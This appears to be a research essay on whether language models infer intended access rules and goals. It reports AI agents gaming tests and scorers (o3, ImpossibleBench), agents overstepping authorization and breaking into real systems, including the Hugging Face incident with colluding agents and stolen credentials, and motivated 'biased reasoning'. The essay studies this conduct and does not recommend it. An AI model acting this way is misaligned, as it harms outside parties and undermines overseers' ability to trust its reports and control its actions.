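Neither this report nor the November findings describe criminals using AI to discover a flaw like the one in the invoice page. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Google learned of the login flaw by analysing an attack program, and it learned of the automated attacks from a server the operator had left exposed. But someone who uses a model to find a page that returns other people's invoices may need no special program and leave only ordinary requests in the victim's logs.

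### Which defenders benefit

The advantage probably depends on who can read the code and who can install a fix. Suppose a company runs its billing application only on its own servers. Outsiders can't read the code, the staff can say what they intended, and one repair protects every customer without revealing the rule the code broke. The company should gain more from these models than its attackers do, if it uses them and has people to read the reports.

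Open-source software that thousands of organizations install for themselves is a harder case. Attackers have the code, the manual and each new patch. After WPIDE's developers fixed the flaw that Otto found, every site still had to install the update. Over the next few years, attackers may gain more from models than sites that are slow to update do.

*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports Mandiant's finding that when attackers use a flaw, their first attack now comes an average of seven days before the patch. Installing updates faster can't help against attacks that start before a patch exists, but scanning code before release can. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google's security products business, expects developers eventually to build such scans into their normal work, which would make new code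 harder to attack than ever. deSouza warns of a "critical window of risk" before that happens, while older software still has its flaws.

People who have a coding agent build an application for them may be in the weakest position. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in most of the agent-built applications they examined. The owners know who should see what, which an attacker doesn't, but many can't read the code or judge a report about it. A model could ask them in ordinary language whether one customer should be able to open another's invoice, then check whether the code matches their answer.

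## Does inferring access rules carry over to inferring goals?

Code and instructions are both imperfect records of what someone wanted. A developer who wants customers to read only their own invoices may write a page that shows them everyone's. A manager who asks an AI agent to plan the morning's deliveries may forget to mention that one driver has to be back by ten. Reward functions, the scores that an AI system is designed to maximize, can also fail to capture what the designer wanted. If language models can infer a developer's intended rule from flawed code, perhaps they can also infer the goal behind a flawed instruction or reward.

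### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalized this idea for rewards before language models could do it well. It proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying on dirt paths and off the grass. Her reward function works on the terrain she has in mind. The robot later comes to lava, which Alice never considered, and may drive into it if it takes the reward literally.

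The method assumes that designers tend to state rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they are thinking of. Let w* be the true reward, w̃ the stated one and M the environment the designer had in mind. Then

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) × P(w*)

The left side is the probability that w* is what the designer wants, given what the designer stated. It is proportional to the probability that someone who wanted w* would state w̃, times the prior probability of w*. For the middle term, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use

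P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how well the behaviour that w̃ produces in M scores on the true reward, and β is how competent the designer is.

In a made-up example, the robot can reach the target by a dirt path or by a shortcut over the grass, and Alice can state either "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". If Alice cares about the grass, the path is worth 2 to her and the shortcut 0. If she doesn't, the path is worth 1 and the shortcut 2. With β = 1, Alice would state "avoid grass" 88% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. If the robot starts with even odds, it should be 77% confident that Alice cares about the grass after hearing "avoid grass".

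Now suppose the robot also thinks lava is equally likely to be harmless or ruinous. Neither route crosses lava, so V is the same in both cases, and Alice would be equally likely to state "avoid grass". The robot's odds on lava therefore stay even. Alice's failure to mention a penalty for lava isn't evidence that she doesn't mind it, because she would have left it out either way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample reward functions that could plausibly be the true one, then choose a route that does well even under the worst of them. The robot reliably avoided lava in simple simulated maps. It did less well when a program first sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target, because the program could label lava as the target.

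The same reasoning applies to the invoice page. Its developer probably tested it by opening an account's own invoices, which the owner-only, shared and accountant policies all allow. The page worked equally well in these tests whichever policy the developer intended, so Ben's ability to open Ana's invoice is no evidence that anyone wanted him to. The choice between the policies then depends on the prior, which for a language model is what it has learned about invoices. The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result only by assuming a fairly competent designer. It also requires the environment the designer had in mind as an input, and a tool that reads code seldom has a record of which requests the developer tried.

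Caution has drawbacks in both settings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold, and they expect robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. An application that denied every request its developer had not considered would lock out Caro the accountant, which is over-restriction.

### How goals differ from access rules

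An access rule either allows or denies each request, so there are only 512 possible policies for the nine requests in the invoice example. Goals can be met to different degrees, and they conflict with one another. A manager wants short delivery routes, punctual deliveries and drivers who get home on time, and may never have considered how much of one to give up for another.

Access rules also follow strong conventions. Most firms don't let one customer see another's bills, so a model that guesses this rule will usually be right. A model has no comparable convention to rely on when guessing which countries and years someone has in mind when they ask for a report on home delivery of medicines.

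Perhaps the most important difference is that a person's goal may not be settled when a model tries to infer it. A company can say whether Caro may read everyone's invoices, and its answer settles the matter. Inverse reward design likewise assumes a true reward that the designer "knows implicitly" (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). But people often work out what they want as they go. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent. They examined 203 cases in which a researcher rephrased a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that was missing from the first. The researchers had presumably just left out some of this information, but they may not have known other parts until they read the answer.

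These contrasts are not absolute. The people behind an application can also disagree about access, as the KeePass dispute showed, and some goals are as definite as any permission. But even a complete set of access rules leaves most of a goal unspecified. For example, an agent with permission to delete files can still delete the wrong ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted as well as whether it is allowed. It recommends that permission systems treat the two separately.

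### Do models notice what an instruction leaves out?

Models can often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked only to answer, they nearly always did, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

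The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent awareness was just a tendency to label questions ambiguous. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

Newer research agents have a similar problem. Wen and colleagues removed details from hundreds of research questions and gave both versions to three agents. The answers to the vaguer questions covered significantly less of what the original questions asked for, although their citations were about as accurate. A user would get a well-sourced report on a somewhat different subject. Most often the agents gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued instead of asking.

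A wrong guess can do more damage when an agent runs live software. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named its target, and how far a mistake would spread. They chose these because a standard access control model uses the same facts (the action, the object and the environment) to decide a request. Within each task, the software and the correct action stayed the same, so differences in behaviour came from the wording.

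Five combinations of model and scaffold acted on the wrong object, or more broadly than necessary, in 27% to 46% of all runs and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted at all. Among runs with an action, the share in which the agent did the right thing and nothing more fell from 68% when the instruction named the target exactly to 9% when it described the target most vaguely. Vague wording about the action did less harm, since an agent that knows the target can often work out what to do with it.

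The agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, but not when a mistake would do more damage. How often they asked also depended on the scaffold. One small OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own scaffold and 11% in another. Such tests therefore partly measure whether the scaffold gives the model an easy way to ask. Ji and colleagues used mostly small models and turned off the confirmations that many companies require, so their rates do not predict how often accidents will happen.

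### Do models ask about the right things?

Asking users for missing details can help models. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from a well-known set of programming tasks and found that letting models interact with a user improved their performance by up to 74%. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested eight leading agents on tasks that depended on a user's standing rules. Supplying the missing rules raised accuracy by 62 to 77 percentage points, but the agents learned few of the rules themselves, even when the researchers forced them to ask a question.

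Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured whether agents ask about what matters. They wrote 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses, in which an "operator" knows facts that are missing from the request and the records. For each hidden fact h, they calculated

Δ(h) = min over plans x of max { loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true }

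Loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. Δ(h) is the most an agent can lose by not knowing h, even if it chooses the safest plan. In a task with two vehicles, one hidden fact is that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, Δ for this fact is 0.35, so even the safest plan could cost 35% more than necessary. Another hidden fact is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. Its Δ is 0 because the same plan is best either way, even though the fact sounds just as important. An agent that thinks about its plan should therefore ask about vehicle 1 first.

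| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not work | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when told every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could mostly solve the problems once they had the facts. The three that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the matching facts that did not matter. On most of the larger tasks, they showed no clear preference for the facts that mattered.

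The test makes asking questions harder than it needs to be, because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. "Are there any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. Tang and colleagues adopted this rule to stop agents from collecting every fact at once, but a real manager would often answer that question. People are, however, less helpful than many test designers assume when responding to a wrong plan. When 19 volunteers played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% when a language model played the operator.

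*CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask questions when instructions are vague. It asked on 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 84% of all cases, including those with clear instructions. The low rates of asking elsewhere may therefore reflect what developers have rewarded so far more than a limit on what models can learn.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) is one of the few experiments here that test guessing by itself. It gave models a person's plan and only part of the person's goal. In a block-stacking puzzle, the model might know that block 5 should end up on block 1 but not that the person also wants to be holding block 2. None of the models asked about the missing part. When told to name the full goal, they had mixed success under a strict standard that allowed no missing or extra items. Inferring the goal from the plan is close to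 what a flaw finder does, since the plan contains traces of the goal just as code contains traces of the rule.

### Is there evidence of transfer?

None of these studies measures flaw finding and goal inference in the same models, so they don't test whether one ability carries over to the other. Researchers could test this directly by asking several models to find permission flaws in an application, then giving them vague instructions for work on it. The instructions would come from people whose wishes the researchers had recorded. If the models that were best at one task were also best at the other, that would be some evidence of a shared ability.

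Separate studies tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on inferring access rules and on inferring goals. Running inside Claude Code, it told vulnerable code from fixed code in 80% of the pairs that Yang, Kang and colleagues used to test FLINT. In Tang and colleagues' tests, 81% of its first plans could not work. But the model could read the evidence about permissions in the repository, whereas only the operator knew the facts about the vehicles, so the contrast mainly shows that skill at reading evidence doesn't help when the evidence is missing.

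The study that most closely links inferring access rules to inferring goals tests whether agents stay within the authority a user gives them in ordinary language. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases. In a typical one, a user asks which e-mails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. Models that completed more tasks did not overstep less often, and more reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% with little, 19.1% with much).

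That is mild evidence against the hope that general capability brings a better sense of what people want. But an agent may overstep because it misjudged the limits or because it ignored them, and the test doesn't separate these two causes or measure flaw finding. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, though agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways.

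### The argument over GPT-4 and human values

A 2023 dispute concerns how a model's grasp of people's wishes bears on the danger from advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long warned that such systems could be catastrophic, often illustrating the problem with instructions that leave something out. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie hurls her out of it. Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

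In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic. He accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His argument was about something between understanding and caring, a usable procedure that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. MIRI had described this as hard to build, but anyone could now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. GPT-4 also mostly did what people meant, even when they worded their requests loosely.

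Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of wishes matters because all of that detail has to get into what the AI wants, and "getting it into the AI's predictive model is not sufficient". Bensinger argued that giving an AI the right preferences should be harder than teaching it to predict, because training can correct the mistakes an AI makes from false beliefs about people, but an AI with the wrong preferences may predict just as well as any other.

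Another commenter objected that trainers can penalize bad conduct as heavily as false beliefs, so a model should learn to act well too. Bensinger replied that an AI with some unrelated goal could conclude that pleasing its trainers was the best way to achieve it, and would then behave exactly like an AI with the intended goal. The disagreement is largely about whether training can distinguish the two.

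MIRI's writings support both readings of its past views. A 2017 research agenda that Barnett quotes warns that a system's ability to work out the intended goals is not enough. But it also calls writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. Barnett is right that language models have made writing out intentions easier. A model that reports a missing permission check also puts the rule into words that the developer can accept or correct, which no earlier tool could do for an unfamiliar application.

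This progress is greatest for values that most people share. GPT-4 can answer moral questions sensibly, and a model can predict that invoices are normally private, but neither ability is enough to work out what three particular partners had agreed. Flaw reports also don't answer Yudkowsky's objection. A model could correctly predict that the developer didn't want Ben to have access to Ana's invoice, and report the flaw, yet still open the invoice itself to finish a task.

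## Do models act on the intent they infer?

An agent that opens Ana's invoice while working for Ben may have misread what the company wanted, or it may have understood and opened it anyway. Better inference would prevent only the misreading. The invoice reaches the wrong person in both cases, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone which happened.

To tell whether a model failed to infer the user's intent or inferred it and didn't act on it, researchers ask the model whether its action matched the user's wishes, read the reasoning it wrote before acting, or state the intent plainly and see whether its behaviour changes. None of these methods is conclusive. A model's account of itself may be wrong or incomplete. Stating the intent gives the model information about what the user wants but also adds pressure to comply, so either could explain an improvement in behaviour.

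### A test suite is also an imperfect specification

Much of the evidence comes from tasks that a program scores automatically. Suppose the billing company wants only owners to read their invoices and asks an agent to repair the page. It supplies four tests: Ana and Ben can each open their own invoice, and neither can open the other's. If T is the set of requests that the tests cover, the repaired code passes when

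P_impl(q) = P(q) for every request q in T

T contains four of the nine possible requests. Each of the other five can be allowed or denied, so 2⁵ = 32 policies pass, and the company wants only one of them. One of the other 31 lets Ana and Ben read Caro's invoice, and another stops Caro from reading anything.

An agent that finds the real repair difficult could instead write code that recognizes the four tested requests and returns the expected answer to each. It would get full marks without making the repair. This is reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure in a way its designer did not intend.

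Finding this shortcut takes much the same skill as finding the original flaw. In both cases, the model looks for places where a rule that a computer enforces differs from what somebody meant by it. That rule is the page's code when the model audits the page, and the test suite when it games the tests. A model that gets better at finding such flaws will probably get better at gaming tests too.

### What o3 answered about its own shortcuts

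METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an early attempt to find out whether a model knew that its shortcuts were unwanted. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a range of programming and research tasks. One task was to write a program that did a calculation quickly. The program o3 wrote looked up the answer that the scoring code had already computed, and kept that code from timing it properly.

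METR then asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted, so each explanation seems to fit some of its behaviour.

Older systems could not have given either answer. METR mentions a program that learned to score in a boat-racing game without racing properly. It had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was not playing the game as intended.

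Judging a finished plan is easier than noticing a problem while making one, so o3's later answers are imperfect evidence of what it had worked out beforehand. With OpenAI's help, METR also confirmed that o3's private reasoning in a sample of flagged runs described the same shortcuts, which shows that o3 planned them but not that it considered them unwanted at the time.

METR also tried stating the intent. On one task, o3 planned a shortcut in 80% of 20 runs. METR then added various sentences to the instructions and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, reproduces the results:

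| Addition to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned a shortcut |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance. But if o3 had simply misread the task, at least one of these sentences should have helped a lot. METR suggests that o3 may have treated the tests as a game in which finding unconventional solutions was part of the challenge. If so, o3 did misread the task, and kept misreading it even when asked not to cheat.

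How often o3 took shortcuts depended heavily on the task. METR found them in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and in every run on one research task, perhaps because o3 could see the scoring code for that kind of task. METR knew of only one case in which people it paid to do the same tasks, with a bonus for high scores, did something similar. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which compared five models from 2024 and 2025, found that o3 took the most shortcuts by far, often after being told not to.

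### Tests that contradict the task

It can be hard to decide whether a clever solution is a violation. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests for ordinary programming tasks so that no correct program can pass them. In one task, the model has to count the whole numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The right answer for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A model can pass only by departing from the written description or interfering with the tests, so its pass rate is its rate of violations.

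Each task had either one test with an altered expected answer or an extra test that contradicted an existing one. In the main experiments, models were instructed to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with it. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks in large software projects that had one altered answer. It passed 54% of those with contradictory tests, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. On short programming problems with one altered answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

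Some of these passes may be honest mistakes. A single odd test can look like a requirement missing from the description, and a model working on a large project may not notice that two tests contradict each other.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the wording of the instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, replacing loose instructions with the strictest ones cut GPT-5's rate of passing the tests from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. The loosest wording asked models to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that chose the tests had not clearly disobeyed its instructions. Stricter wording helped much less in the large projects, where it cut GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

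Letting models flag the task for a person and end the run worked better there. In the usual set-up, a model that failed the tests received an error message and another turn, even if it had correctly identified the bad test. With the option to flag, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the option had much less effect on Opus 4.1. The option adds no information about what the code should do, so GPT-5 could evidently recognize most of the contradictions, and without the option it often passed the tests anyway.

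### Results for 2026 models

Newer models still take such shortcuts. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to take one in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one METR benchmark. On another METR test, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models do this more often. One 2026 comparison found that they generally do, except for the GPT models, and another found the opposite.

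Not every shortcut in these counts clearly goes against what the user wanted. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution. This defeats the purpose of a benchmark, but a programmer at work would normally use an existing fix. Some real users have had clearer grounds for complaint. Rogero cites a study in which the research organization Transluce searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and weakened safety checks. In one collection, nearly 2% of the sessions had flagrant or highly consequential cases.

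In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic gave models impossible tasks with and without an instruction not to cheat:

| Model | Coding, no instruction | Coding, with instruction | Computer use, no instruction | Computer use, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
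| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less to begin with and responded more to the instruction. But it still cheated on a fifth of the coding tasks after Anthropic told it not to, even though most people would find that instruction easy to understand.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes further improvement. The model ignores explicit constraints less than earlier Claude models, and its rate of successful cheating in training is at or near the lowest of any recent model. But when Anthropic's staff used it, the model occasionally worked around safeguards or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, always in an attempt to finish the user's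 task.

### When a misreading suits the task

An agent that overstates its authorization is wrong about an access rule that applies to itself. Agents have to infer such rules whenever their instructions don't list everything they may do.

Anthropic studied this by assessing four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models could attack, so the people who set up the exercises share the blame for any misunderstanding.

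Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of the exercise's fictional target. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead significantly less often. It seems to have carelessly misread the situation, a mistake that better information could correct.

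By contrast, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic also reran this exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

Anthropic then showed the same evidence, piece by piece and without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often when that would have meant abandoning its task. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning".

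This behaviour falls between misreading and defiance. The model's stated belief was false, as in an honest mistake, but the mistake seems to have depended on the model's goal. More skill at inferring intent might not help, because a skilled reasoner can also find better excuses. Anthropic first explained the incidents by saying the models believed their targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

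In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. This was correct, so it is hard to know how they would behave on a real network.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*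 (2026).

Each agent was told to attack a practice program using only one specified vulnerability, and warned that any other approach would fail. But the benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs cannot be broken into that way, so the task was impossible for many agents. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

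Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without completing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and they sought more information about the scorer from Hugging Face's systems. METR had AI tools classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was cited by 97 agents, finding solutions or records of other attempts by 89, and helping other agents by 21. Many agents gave more than one reason. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

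The agents correctly inferred the rule that the designers intended, but wrongly assumed that the scorer enforced it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got their answers, so they could have submitted those answers and received full marks. Understanding the rule may have made the outcome worse, because agents unaware of it could have cheated on the benchmark and stopped there.

METR also looked for signs that the agents knew they were out of bounds. In samples of 10 to 30 records, agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended. METR found no agent that concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

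A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another continued to use stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. One agent asked the others about e-mailing a researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulating a person. METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

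The agents' goal was nonetheless narrow. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI's explanation, quoted by Reece (2026), is that the agents rarely "gave up", even when a task appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks as they reasoned for longer.

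These findings may not apply to the models that most people use. About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. METR could not run this model itself. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, to analyse most of the records. METR found that Sol's analyses often adopted the agents' perspective uncritically.

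Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the findings, criticized the investigation's narrow scope and OpenAI's right to remove material from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions the report points out. Some commenters also blamed the benchmark's many impossible tasks, which METR agrees drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But impossible tasks don't explain why agents chose a route they had recognized as forbidden.

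### What better inference would change

A model that inferred intent better would make fewer honest mistakes. It might have realized that a company with a familiar name was not part of an exercise, or noticed what a vague instruction left out. Many users would benefit, because they mostly want agents to do ordinary work correctly and have no reason to give them impossible tasks.

Inferring intent better might also reduce some behaviour that looks deliberate. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification, which suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. If they mistakenly believe the exploit is legitimate, stating the intent more clearly should help, as it did for GPT-5 on short problems. But if the justification is an excuse, as it may have been for Mythos 5, the model could just give a different one.

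An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero also describes, largely removed the need for inference by training o3 on statements about what users and developers wanted and what the grader preferred. In tests where these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so at later stages of its training. This is good evidence that a model can have the relevant information about people's wishes and still follow the score. However, the experiment covers only one model from 2025, and the results for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 suggest that developers can weaken the tendency.

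METR's 2025 report gives the most likely source of the tendency, which is reinforcement learning. This kind of training rewards a model for successful results, so it strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating that the scorer doesn't catch. Anthropic found that some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and that the model began guessing them in other tasks too. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training. It also found that adding training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

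Another method, inoculation prompting, changes the stated intent instead of the reward. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the scorer is acceptable. A model that does this is following instructions, so the training doesn't also teach it to ignore what people want. According to Rogero, this has reduced the wider bad behaviour that can come from learning to reward hack, but researchers don't fully understand why it works, and it has gaps.

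An ownership check on the billing company's invoice page would stop Ben's agent from opening Ana's invoice, whether the agent had misread the policy or ignored it. Anthropic likewise believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. Such barriers have to withstand an agent that is looking for a way through, and the barriers around OpenAI's agents failed to do so.
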